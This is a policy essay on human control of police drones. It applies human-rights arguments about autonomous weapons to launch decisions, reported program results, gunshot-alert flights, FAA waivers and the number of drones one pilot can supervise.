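Software might still prove faster or more accurate than any pilot. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns separates two questions: whether machines *can* target properly and whether they *should*. On the first, he compares machines with real people rather than with perfection, and he calls people's compliance with the law of war "appallingly low." He accepts that machines might someday do better, but he still answers no to the second question.

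Heyns's reason is dignity. He says a fully autonomous weapon reduces the person in its sights to a target, processed as zeros and ones. Nobody considers at the time whether there is an alternative in that case, because programmers made the decision earlier, about hypothetical people. The person also loses the hope that someone will take pity or change their mind at the last moment. Heyns cites a German Constitutional Court ruling that struck down a law allowing the defense minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down. The law might have saved lives on the ground, but the court found that it violated the dignity of the people on board.

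In 2014 Heyns saw no "quick and easy answer" when the right to life and the right to dignity conflict, but by 2015 he had concluded that if fully autonomous weapons could save lives, this was "a benefit we have to do without."

Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that other scholars have criticized the reliance on dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey* that if people program and deploy a weapon to carry out a lawful attack, it is not obvious how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who pulls a trigger. This objection is weaker in policing, because the programmers could not have known the facts that would make it lawful to shoot the man with the knife.

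Heyns's argument from dignity faces a harder problem when police may lawfully kill, because someone else's life is normally at stake. If police refuse to use a machine that would have saved that person, they protect the attacker's dignity but let the victim die. Heyns would accept this outcome, but many people would not, and a department that relies on dignity alone should expect this objection. The department can also justify keeping a person in charge on the grounds of accountability and the availability of a remote pilot.

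### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own case on a soldier's choice not to kill. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. That law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, though the shot would have been lawful. A weapon that fires whenever the law allows would remove this kind of mercy from war.

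Police have less room for mercy of this kind in the most serious cases, because the law already requires much of it. An officer who follows the rules fires only when a life depends on it, so holding back may let the victim die. The freedom to hold back matters more at lower levels of force. An officer who could lawfully use pepper spray may decide to keep talking. Software programmed to spray whenever the rules allow would use force in those cases too.

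Under the UN principles, governments must not punish officers who, in compliance with the rules, refuse an order to use force. Officers who obey a manifestly unlawful order cannot use it as a defense if they had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. These rules assume that the order is carried out by a person who can refuse it. They give the first control question, whether a person can refuse this step, a firmer basis in policing than the American military directive gives it in war. Looking at the law as a whole, Shany and Shereshevsky also find more support for meaningful human control in human rights law than in the law of war.

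### Most police drones only watch

All of these arguments concern force. Heyns's test applies to the release of force, so a camera drone, which releases none, would pass it even if software chose whom the drone followed all day.

Drone footage can still lead to force. In Chula Vista, officers acting on drone video ordered everyone out of a car over an airsoft gun. Surveillance can also affect people even when no force follows. Heyns and Kiai warned that recording protesters can discourage people from assembling or speaking.

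Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between a weapon that decides for itself and software that advises a person who decides. A camera drone is the second kind of system. They also report critics' worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. An officer has full control of a holstered gun but may be reacting to a label that software put on a blurry object.

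A department using these drones has to treat watching someone as a decision in its own right. Heyns's point about official decisions applies here because the right to have a person consider one's case doesn't depend on the use of force. Before a drone follows someone, a person should have a reason for following them and be able to state it. Brehm asks that people stay involved enough in algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind a particular result, and a department can ask the same about a software alert. The operator should also tell officers which parts of a report come from the camera image, which from software and which from inference. Privacy law and, in Europe, the EU's AI Act add further limits.

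### Police drones fly every day

The military debate focuses on the individual attack, which has a beginning and an end. Brehm wants commanders to limit each attack in time and place so that they can notice when circumstances change. A police drone program has no such end, and Chula Vista's has flown 25,000 missions since October 2018, about nine a day.

Even if every one of those flights had a good reason and an attentive pilot, drones could still fly over one neighborhood several times a week without anyone having chosen that. If just one flight in a thousand gave officers a seriously false description, 25,000 flights would produce 25 such descriptions.

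Heyns made a related complaint in his last report to the General Assembly, in 2016. He wrote that the weapons debate tended to concentrate on isolated cases, when what mattered was the effect of using the weapons over time. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked in 2010 whether widespread use of robots in city policing would alienate the people they were supposed to help.

Residents under police drone flights pay for the drones, vote for the council that approves them, and may need to call the police themselves. None of them can refuse a flight over their yard, so someone must be able to refuse on their behalf. A pilot can turn down one launch, but only a body with authority over the program can decide that there are too many launches, or too many in one place. That body needs launch totals by neighborhood, type of call and result, and the power to shrink or end the program.

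Accountability also has to extend beyond the pilot. The United Nations principles give people affected by force access to an independent process, including a court. A resident whom a drone followed by mistake has suffered much less harm, but still needs a way to complain and someone outside the drone unit to review the record.

### The treaty talks do not cover policing

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with weapons as means of warfare. Heyns told its members in 2015 that they had no mandate over law enforcement, and that part of the problem would "fall through the cracks" unless human rights bodies took it up. In 2016 he warned the General Assembly that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, did not deal with these weapons in domestic policing.

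He also objected to the usual name, "lethal autonomous weapon systems." Police are more likely to automate tear gas, rubber bullets or electric-shock devices, which the word "lethal" leaves out. In his 2014 report, he asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in policing and private security.

The drafting that states agreed to in November 2026 will take place under the same convention. A text limited to armed conflict could forbid an army to use a weapon in battle without stopping a police department from buying it. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies in all circumstances, including peacetime policing. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control and impose a general duty to keep such control over the use of force, but it would not cover drones that only film.

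For now, binding limits on a police drone must come mostly from national law, local ordinances and the contract with the vendor. Heyns suggested that police weapons might need a review similar to the one for military weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For less-lethal weapons, his report to the United Nations described a test in which a panel of experts with no direct commercial or police interest would examine the weapon, ammunition, sighting device and instructions together, under realistic conditions such as darkness. A department could add the drone's software to that list and repeat the test whenever an update changes what the software decides.

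## Deciding when to launch a drone

A department has three ways to decide which calls get a drone. An operator can listen to calls and choose. Software can apply a rule and propose a launch, which a person then confirms. In automated dispatch, software launches the drone by itself. A person can usually recall the drone in all three cases, but it may already have flown over several streets of houses.

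### Three ways to launch

Drone operators in Chula Vista listen to 911 calls live and decide independently when to launch, according to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the program's data. Pilots in Montgomery County, Maryland, also listen live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed the call, according to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*. In both places, operators can phone the caller with questions.

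An operator who launches a drone early in a call gains time but knows less about the situation. Cory Briggs, a lawyer for a newspaper publisher who sued Chula Vista for drone footage, asked how the videos could be investigative records if police launch "before you even know whether you need to conduct an investigation" (Karp, 2026, *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*). Briggs was arguing about public records, but the same doubt applies to the decision to launch, because thirty seconds into a call the operator may not know whether anyone is in danger.

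The operator can easily decline to launch a drone by leaving it in its dock. But the calls an operator passes over may not be recorded, in which case a supervisor can't tell whether two operators would launch for the same calls.

When software suggests a launch, a pilot who decides against it has to reject a recommendation. Motorola Solutions' *The rise of Drone as First Responder (DFR)*, a seller's guide, advertises AI that flags words such as "gun" or "heart attack" in 911 audio and suggests a launch to the pilot. A pilot who sees only the flagged word can't tell "he has a gun" from "I don't think he has a gun." Refusing is also riskier for the pilot than accepting, because a mistaken refusal means having ignored a recorded warning, while a needless launch only wastes a flight. A department can reduce the pressure to accept by showing pilots the words around the flagged one and by not penalizing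 reasonable refusals.

Motorola Solutions also describes drones that launch as soon as a dispatcher enters a high-priority call. Since a docked drone can take off within about 20 seconds, a supervisor may not learn of the flight until the drone is in the air. Brookhaven's drones take an average of 70 seconds to reach a call, so a supervisor there would have about a minute to read the call and decide whether to recall the drone.

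| | Operator chooses | Software proposes, person confirms | Software launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows before takeoff | What the caller has said so far | The alert, and whatever the person can look up | Possibly nothing |
| Time to decide | No fixed limit, but waiting reduces the drone's lead | Whatever limit the department sets | None before takeoff, then about a minute to recall |
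| Can the person refuse? | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes, by turning down the software | No, only recall |

A human check before launch need not delay a drone much, although speed is the usual argument for launching automatically. In Montgomery County, the median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for the median patrol car. If a person spent 20 seconds checking each call, the drone would take about 7 percent longer and still arrive long before the patrol car.

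Cardiac arrest is an exception to the case for having a person approve every launch. Motorola Solutions cites a Swedish trial in which drones carrying defibrillators arrived before the ambulance in 64 percent of cases, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds. Waiting twenty seconds for approval would use up nearly a fifth of that lead, and the patient may die during the delay. A department could reasonably automate launches for defibrillator deliveries and require a person's approval for all others.

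### Triggers in use and triggers on sale

Most programs launch drones in response to 911 calls and requests from officers. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) states on its program page that its drone unit responds only to these and does not conduct patrols.

Police also use gunshot detectors to prompt launches, with a person making the decision. Omaha's pilots launch drones in response to gunshot alerts, and New York police announced that they would send drones to such alerts, according to Helm's *Drone Police Are Now Real And Your City Could Be Next*, a summary of a Wired investigation. CJTTEC describes a sensor such as a gunshot detector as the usual trigger for an automatic launch, but its detailed example is Miami Beach's trial with body cameras, in which the drone launches after an officer asks for help.

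Flock's Aerodome software and BRINC's LiveOps can both connect to license plate readers, but the published descriptions of the Chula Vista, Los Angeles and Montgomery County programs don't mention launching drones in response to a plate match. Such a launch would need more justification than one prompted by a 911 call, because nobody has asked for help. A match means only that the camera's reading of a plate matched an entry on a list, and the reading or the list may be wrong.

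Motorola Solutions and BRINC also sell a radio that lets an officer summon a drone to the officer's location. In Lakewood, Colorado, drones fly scheduled patrols over busy areas, according to Motorola Solutions. Because these patrols don't require a call, a department that approves drones for emergencies should say whether it is also approving scheduled patrols.

The location of the docks limits which calls drones can answer. Los Angeles expects each rooftop to cover two to three miles, and its proposed sites include The Grove, a shopping center. A $1.8 million retail theft grant pays for part of the equipment. In Asheville, North Carolina, businesses host docks on their roofs in return for security benefits and access to aerial data, according to CJTTEC. When docks are concentrated near businesses, shops can get far more attention than homes even if operators choose fairly among the calls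 within range.

### What the programs report

Departments usually publish how often the drone arrived before officers and how often no officer had to go. Some of the figures come from companies that sell drones. The Los Angeles arrival figure comes from Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*, and the Lakewood figures also come from Skydio. BRINC wrote the account of Schenectady, New York, in the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026). The 10 percent figure for Los Angeles comes from a secondary account, NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*. The Yucaipa Sheriff's Station (2026), in California, reported on only its first two weeks.

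| Program | Flights or calls | Drone arrived first | No officer sent or needed | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, 2018 to May 2026 | 25,000 | 69% | 18.5% | Department |
| Montgomery County, five months | 652 | 74%, when both went | 19.5% | University researcher |
| Los Angeles pilot | About 3,000 in six months | 73%, reported as the year-long pilot ended | 10%, over the six months | Skydio (seller); NationGraph |
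| Yucaipa, two weeks | 114 | 71% | 15% | Sheriff's station |
| Schenectady, since 2025 | 1,529 | 57% | 33% | BRINC (seller) |
| Lakewood, 11 weeks | 590 | 77% | 38% | Skydio (seller) |

The two highest shares of calls closed without an officer both come from sellers. Motorola Solutions credits Chula Vista with closing 25 percent of calls remotely, but the police department's own totals give 18.5 percent. Motorola may be using an old figure. The department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reported avoiding a patrol visit on 589 of about 2,500 calls, or 24 percent.

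Published response times for the same program vary even more. The Chula Vista Police Department reports an average of 97 seconds, but only for flights on which the drone arrived before patrol officers. This excludes about 7,800 flights, probably including many of the slowest. For the most urgent calls in 2024, Government Technology found averages of about 3.5 minutes for drones and nearly 8 for patrol cars. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives four to five minutes for Chula Vista's drones on 911 calls.

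Response times also depend on when timing starts. NationGraph reports an average of 64 seconds for Montgomery County's drones and compares it with a national average of about seven minutes for patrol cars. Measured from the call, the county's median was 4.6 minutes, so the 64 seconds probably covers little more than the flight. A buyer should ask for drone and patrol times on the same calls, both measured from when the phone rang.

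A pilot program in Oceanside, California, halved response times for top-priority calls, and police are adding two drones, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). If response time is measured to the drone's arrival, it can fall by half without officers arriving any sooner. An earlier view from overhead is a real improvement for some calls, but it doesn't shorten the wait for people who need an officer.

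### Which calls get a drone

Disturbances were the largest category in all three published breakdowns of Chula Vista's drone flights, making up 37 percent in the department's 2020 report, 27 percent in Western City and nearly 12 percent in Government Technology's analysis. Psychological evaluations made up 16 percent in the 2020 report. Government Technology's analysis put mental health evaluations at 6 percent and domestic violence at 5 percent.

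Chula Vista may have changed which calls it answers with drones, but the way it labels calls can also change. A sergeant told Government Technology that the department had begun recoding calls on its public site because the label "unknown problem" confused people. Some thought it meant nothing serious, but it could refer to a call in which the caller only screamed.

EFF cites the same analysis to argue that emergencies with armed suspects may make up only a small portion of flights, and that many flights respond to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. EFF seems right about how far drone use has spread. But a call's label alone doesn't show how dangerous the call was, so to answer the criticism, a department needs to record what the operator knew at launch.

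Chula Vista also shows that a drone program can shrink after growing. Its drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5 percent of all calls that year. The program averaged roughly 360 missions a month between March 2022 and July 2024, and roughly 230 between July 2024 and May 2026. The sergeant said the department had reduced the calls eligible for a drone because of privacy concerns, and now doesn't send one to some calls unless it learns more. Other causes may have contributed to the drop.

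Los Angeles has gone the other way. The department extended its 90-day trial by another 90 days. Less than two months into the trial, the city council asked about using drones against illegal fireworks, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Illegal Fireworks* (2026). Dispatchers usually give fireworks complaints the lowest priority, which allows them an hour to send someone.

On December 8, 2025, before the trial had ended, the police department's operations office requested a donation to fund an expansion. The request, in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Donation Valued at $2,100,000.00 from the Los Angeles Police Foundation* (2026), describes the pilot as "highly successful" but gives no outcome figures. The commission unanimously approved it in February, according to *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). The LA Local (2026) reported that the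 department made 3,030 drone flights in support of calls from June through December 2025 and passed that number in the first four months of 2026. The department has also sent drones to protests to survey crowds.

### Evidence with a comparison group

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former Salt Lake City police officer, ran what the university calls the first randomized trial of drones as first responders. The trial ran in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026. On nearly half of the 652 flights, the drone arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. Response times also improved on calls that got no drone, which suggests the drones freed officers for other work.

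That last result is the most useful one for a police chief, because a department can't learn it from drone logs. The university's announcement doesn't specify whether calls, shifts or days were randomized, so it is hard to judge how well the trial rules out other causes. The announcement also includes no results on crime or use of force. Mourtgos has since completed a study in a large city meant to address use of force and workload.

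The trial also tested an older setup, in which a pilot on the roof kept the drone in sight. In July 2026 the county announced a move to twelve docks at six sites with no rooftop observer, according to DroneXL (2026). The new setup may be faster or cover more calls, but the trial didn't test it.

San Francisco police designed their own trial of drones for lower-priority calls. Under the plan, which Coles (2026) registered in *Trial Phoenix*, a pilot flips a coin for each eligible call to decide whether to send a drone. A second district without drones provides another comparison. The trial measures waiting time, time to close the call, how the call ended and officer safety, so it won't show an effect on crime or force against the public either. A coin flip is a fair way to choose if pilots can't ignore a result they dislike. Having a computer assign the calls and log each result would remove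 that doubt.

*Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a review for Berkeley's police oversight board, compared how often San Francisco police solved crimes that often drew drones and crimes that rarely did. After police began using drones, the yearly gain in the share of cases solved rose by 0.6 percentage points for robbery, assault and burglary, which often drew drones, and by 5.9 points for rape, arson and larceny, which rarely did.

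Maftah cites this comparison in recommending that Berkeley's drone proposal be rejected, but notes that it can't establish causation. The gap is due entirely to arson. Without arson, the yearly gain for the crimes that rarely drew drones falls by 0.9 points, and the drone group is slightly ahead. Another version of the slides from the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center gives very different totals, 10 points against 67.3. The comparison is too fragile to support either side. The center also reported that it knew of no peer-reviewed study linking drones to lower crime, and this broader finding is more important for a council.

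### Why arriving first doesn't show less crime or less force

Chula Vista's 17,170 first arrivals show that drones are quick. DroneXL (2026) also treats them as settling whether drones deliver "measurable public safety value," but a drone can't physically separate two people. In 2019 a Chula Vista drone filmed an attack during a domestic dispute while its operator called for a patrol unit. The footage may have helped the officers and later the prosecutor, but the flight would count as a first arrival whether or not the victim was better off.

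Calls closed without an officer are harder to interpret. The drone may show that a reported fight is over, which saves a patrol visit. But operators can also phone the caller, as a department without drones could, and sometimes that conversation may settle the matter. For some of the remaining calls, an officer would have found nobody there, so the drone saved time without changing the outcome. If the operator misses someone who needs help, the department still counts the call as a success unless it checks whether anyone called again from that address.

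The evidence on whether drones reduce police use of force is mostly individual stories. In Fairfax County, Virginia, police sent a drone to a report of a man with a bow and arrow, and it showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars. Police lowered the priority of the call, and the chief told WTOP's *'2026 difference maker'* (2026) that this reduced the risk of force. That is plausible, but the responding officers might have recognized the stick without the drone. A single story also can't be weighed against cases where a drone made officers more alarmed, as in the Chula Vista airsoft gun case.

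To measure drones' effect on the use of force, a department would have to compare how often officers use force on similar calls with and without drones, as CJTTEC suggests, and it would need many calls. Suppose officers use force on one call in a hundred. Over 652 calls, they would use it about six or seven times. If drones halved that, the count would fall to about three, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

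### A thousand gunshot alerts

Automatic launch is most tempting for gunshot alerts, because someone may be bleeding and nobody may have called. Launching on these alerts also produces the most flights over people who have done nothing wrong. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9 percent of alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones. That figure is old and covers one city, so a department's own rate is a better guide if it has one.

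If 9 percent of alerts lead to evidence, a department that sends a drone to 1,000 alerts a year would find no evidence on 910 of those flights. That is two or three flights a day on which the drone searches a neighborhood for a gunman and finds nothing.

The 910 are not all false alarms, since someone may have fired and left, and shell casings are hard to find at night. A drone that arrives quickly might see a person running whom officers would have missed, but it could also miss casings that an officer on foot would find. Residents would experience all 910 flights the same way, whether or not anyone had fired.

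If a person checks each alert, refuses half of the 910 false ones and approves all 90 good ones, the department makes 545 flights and finds nothing on 455 of them, or 83 percent. For the department to find something on half of its flights, the person would have to refuse 820 of the 910 false alerts, or 90 percent, and still approve all the good ones.

A pilot couldn't confirm gunfire from a dot on a map. Listening to the recording again probably wouldn't be enough either, because Chicago's figure counts alerts that the company had already classified as probable gunfire. The pilot needs separate information, such as a 911 call, a nearby camera or an officer who heard the shots. If the department requires such confirmation, it will miss some shootings that nobody reports, and finding those shootings is a main reason departments buy the detectors.

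A city could reasonably accept ten empty flights for each one that finds evidence, especially if the drone might save someone who has been shot. But the council should know that ratio when it decides. The department can reduce the intrusion on residents by sending the drone home after a set number of minutes if the operator sees nothing. Operators should also tell officers that the alert is unconfirmed, so that they don't treat the first person they meet as the gunman.

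### What an agency has to decide

Berkeley's proposed policy lists 13 emergency uses for drones. Maftah considers the narrow list a strength but warns that written limits have not held elsewhere, noting that 78 percent of San Francisco's drone missions concerned property crime. Chula Vista does not send drones to some types of call unless the operator learns more about the incident. This practice is probably easier to follow than a fixed list, because the same label can cover a noisy argument and a stabbing, but it depends on the operator asking for more information.

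Wired examined nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights from July 2021 to September 2023 and found that about one in ten had no stated purpose and no matching 911 call, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. A department can prevent this by setting the software to block launches unless the operator enters a call number or a reason. The operator should state what they expect to see and how it might change the response. For example, they could enter "Caller reports a knife; check whether he is alone," but not just "disturbance."

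Berkeley's policy would require the watch commander, the chief and the city manager to approve each use. Three officials can't do that in the seconds before an emergency launch. They would either delay the drone until patrol officers had arrived or approve whole categories of flights in advance, so nobody would judge the individual call. A better rule would let the pilot refuse any launch, including one requested by a higher-ranking officer, and have a supervisor review refusals afterward. If software launches the drone, the department should name the person who is watching and measure how long that person takes to recall the drone.

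A department should worry if nobody ever refuses a proposed launch. It can find out whether pilots are checking proposals by adding test ones, such as a call that the caller has already canceled, and counting how many they approve. It should also watch for growth in the share of launches that go to low-risk calls, using the same risk labels each year. A rising share of calls closed without an officer, which departments report as a success, can be an early sign of this growth, because the easiest way to raise that share is to send drones to calls that never needed a response.

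## Supervising the flight, and one pilot with several drones

American law holds the remote pilot responsible for a drone in flight. The FAA wrote its rules for remote pilots to keep aircraft from hitting each other or falling on people. For years those rules also limited each pilot to one drone at a time, usually a nearby one. Some police pilots are now allowed to supervise four drones at once from a desk.

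### The line-of-sight rule and its waivers

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a set of FAA rules from 2016. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, a pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver. A pilot watching video of the street may miss a helicopter that someone watching the sky around the drone could spot and avoid.

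Police departments can also fly under Part 91, the general rules for aircraft, which requires pilots to see and avoid one another from inside their aircraft. Drone pilots cannot do that, so a department needs a waiver from this rule too.

The FAA's older emergency waivers were narrow. A "tactical" waiver required the drone to stay within 1,500 feet of its pilot and close to obstacles, according to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*. A pilot at headquarters could not have used that waiver to send a drone across town.

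In spring 2025 the FAA combined its Part 91 public safety waivers into one and made it much quicker to get. A podcast episode about the change is titled *11 Months to 1 Week*. A department now submits a short description of its plans, answers to a questionnaire and two letters about its legal status. After the announcement, the FAA received more than 20 applications in a single day.

The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a list of answers for applicants, describes two versions of the waiver. About 87 percent of applicants fit the first, which generally keeps the drone below 200 feet, or close above a tall object, where few other aircraft fly. The drone must carry a receiver for ADS-B, the signal many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The second version allows flight up to 400 feet but requires equipment,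 such as radar or acoustic sensors, that can also detect aircraft not broadcasting ADS-B.

Both waivers last four years and make a human observer optional. The 200-foot version sets no maximum distance between the drone and the pilot. It lifts the pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft but keeps a separate duty not to create a collision hazard. The pilot is therefore responsible for staying clear of aircraft that may never appear on the screen, such as an old helicopter without a transmitter.

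### How many waivers there are

Published counts range from about 50 to 1,600, largely because people have counted different things. The hardest two to reconcile are about 50 waivers up to early 2024 and 976 up to April 2025. If both counted the same thing, the FAA would have issued more than 900 waivers in just over a year, when it had not yet sped up the process.

More likely, the 50 were permissions for routine DFR flights, while the 976 that an FAA representative reported to EFF also included emergency waivers. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an article by Player and Stoltz for the drone maker Skydio, says that more than 600 agencies got tactical waivers before the FAA retired them in 2024. Those waivers would account for most of the gap.

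EFF also counts more than 1,000 agencies that obtained waivers under the new process between April 2025 and February 2026. Adding these to the 976 would count many agencies twice, because the FAA no longer renews the old waivers and their holders have to apply for the new one. The FAA's public list had 1,600 entries by the end of November 2026, but it lists waivers rather than agencies, and the Boulder police appear at least twice.

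Some public safety waivers don't cover DFR. According to the FAA's checklist for one Part 107 waiver, for example, that waiver is not for docks or DFR programs. A council member can find out what the local department may do by reading its waiver, which the FAA's list links to.

### Part 108 and the end of the certified pilot

All these waivers are exceptions to rules built around a pilot. Under Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, flights beyond visual line of sight would become routine, and the organization flying the drone would carry most of the responsibility. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and staff training, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary.

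A police pilot rarely decides how many drones the department flies or how many colleagues are on shift, so it makes sense to hold the people who do decide responsible for the result. The weakness of this approach is that each operator would define its own training, which Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* criticizes. A supervisor who has never flown the system could accept responsibility for it without being able to understand its limits, which is the failure of tracing that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

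Flight coordinators might also lose some power to intervene. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), commenters told the FAA that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could not steer the drones, and argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. A coordinator could presumably order a drone home, but might be unable to guide it around a wire that its sensors had missed.

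Pilots of crewed aircraft object to a different provision, which in some circumstances would require an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. The proposal would also bar drones from broadcasting on ADS-B, so the pilot who has to give way might have no way of knowing the drone was there. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

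The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It missed Congress's December 7 deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal on all of these points. Until it comes out, police departments will keep flying under waivers.

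European law already places more of the responsibility on organizations. In the European Union, an operator generally needs authorization to fly beyond line of sight, based on an assessment of risks in the air and on the ground, and has legal duties separate from the pilot's. But EU aviation law leaves police and border flights to national governments unless they choose to apply the common rules, so conditions vary by country. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also authorizes flights beyond line of sight operator by operator.

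### What the drone does alone, and how a pilot takes over

When Skydio's software picks the route to a call, it accounts for terrain, buildings, height limits and the department's preferences. The pilot can take manual control or tell the drone to pause, descend or come back.

The software also handles emergencies. A drone returns by itself if its battery runs low or it loses its link. If it can't land in its dock, it goes to a landing zone the department chose in advance. If it loses control in the air, it releases a parachute.

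While the link is down, the pilot cannot stop or redirect the drone. The only human control left is the settings someone entered before takeoff, such as the height of the return flight. The FAA warns crews who launch from moving vehicles to update those settings often, because there may be new obstacles on the way back. A new construction crane near a fixed dock creates the same problem, so someone should be responsible for checking.

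A lost link also affects officers on the ground, who may be approaching a house because the pilot has told them the suspect is still inside. When the picture disappears, the pilot needs to tell them at once that nobody is watching the door.

A pilot can take over with a single click but needs longer to decide what to do next. The pilot first has to work out which way the drone is facing, what is near it and why the software was doing what it was doing. To find out whether its pilots have enough time, a department should measure how long they take to give the first correct command after an unexpected alert.

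### Two collisions

The most instructive accident for police involved a pilot flying a single drone without a dock. In August 2021, a York Regional Police drone hit a small Cessna that was coming in to land at Buttonville airport, near Toronto. Nobody was hurt, but the plane suffered substantial damage. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the drone's pilot was probably overloaded with tasks, which limited the pilot's ability to watch the sky and hear the airport radio calls.

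That pilot was legally in charge and physically nearby. The collision happened despite human control because the police work took up attention that the flight needed. Pilots at every drone desk face the same competition for their attention, and each added drone makes it worse.

In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Los Angeles wildfires and left a fist-sized hole. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called the collision "the reason we need this regulation" when promoting Part 108, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The drone's owner, a private individual, had flown it more than a mile away and lost sight of it. The case is a good argument for detection equipment but weak evidence about trained police crews. The two accidents are also too few to give a rate, so a department should ask its vendor for crashes and lost links per thousand flights.

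### One pilot, four drones

The expedited waiver covers one pilot flying one drone. In September 2025 the Las Vegas police announced that the FAA had let a single pilot supervise up to four drones. Twelve more public safety agencies, including those in New York, San Francisco and Omaha, received similar approvals in March 2026. Private security firms have gone further, and Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports an approval for six drones per pilot.

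Skydio says the FAA has created a streamlined process for these approvals. But *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* (Zoldi) reports that FAA officials told a conference for public safety agencies that they still reviewed public safety requests case by case, with a typical limit of about four drones. The applicant has to show that going from one aircraft to three doesn't raise the chance of a midair collision or an injury on the ground. Both accounts could be right if the paperwork is standard but the FAA still judges each system. DroneXL (2026) noted that the March announcement omitted the conditions attached to each approval.

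In Skydio's *Scaling DFR* (2026), a webinar for customers, two managers describe how departments use the feature. A pilot can send a fresh drone to relieve one whose battery is running low. A pilot can also launch a second drone toward the next call while the current one winds down, then send the first drone home when the second arrives. These uses seem easy to defend, because the pilot is watching only one scene while software flies the other drone through empty air.

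Some pilots also work two live calls at once. One of the managers describes one drone watching a house in case a suspect leaves while another goes to a call about someone with a weapon. He would not try to chase two stolen cars at once. That limit is sensible, but it is one employee's opinion in a webinar, and a department needs its own written limit.

The webinar demonstration shows that much is still left to the pilot. A white border marks the drone that the controls will move, and the pilot switches drones by clicking another video feed. With two drones up, the presenter noticed that both were at about 100 feet and moved one higher by hand. Software makes drones from the same site pause for each other, and Skydio planned to extend this to all its drones within months, though that still wouldn't cover other makers' aircraft. If a plane approaches, the pilot can quickly send every drone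 down to 100 feet with one button, but this puts them all back at the same height.

Police departments accept this extra work because of staffing. Las Vegas had two pilots on the night shift and more than 30 docks. In Skydio's model of a mid-sized city, 18 drones flying around the clock need an average of three pilots on duty and about 15 on the payroll. Those pilots account for roughly 40 percent of the program's cost. If each pilot handles several drones, the average on duty falls to two and the whole program costs 10 percent less.

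A council should know that figure, because it is the cost of keeping one pilot per drone. Having one pilot fly several drones also saves the most at peak hours, when two calls are most likely to need attention at once. Some departments hold drones back from minor calls so that one pilot stays free for a serious one. The feature removes that reason for restraint, which Skydio's manager presents as a benefit.

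### How many drones can one person watch?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple way to estimate this in the early 2000s. They called the number of robots one person can handle the "fan-out":

drones per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone flying to a call can safely go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the operator can use those 60 seconds to attend to three other drones for 20 seconds each. One operator can therefore supervise four drones (60/20 + 1).

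Now suppose the drone has arrived and is filming a man with a knife. Officers need to know the moment he moves toward someone, so the acceptable neglect time is close to zero. The formula gives 0/20 + 1, or one drone per pilot.

The police work differs between the two cases, but the flying barely changes. A hovering drone may even be easier to neglect as an aircraft. A drone at a scene has one neglect time for the FAA's purposes, perhaps a minute or more, and another for the officers who depend on its video. A department that bases its staffing ratio on the aviation approval is using the wrong neglect time.

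Scenes that look quiet are harder to judge. Suppose the pilot watches the door of the suspect's house for 40 seconds of every minute and another call for the other 20. If the suspect needs ten seconds to get from the door to a waiting car, the pilot will miss the whole departure about one time in six. The recording will still show the departure, but it is less useful afterward.

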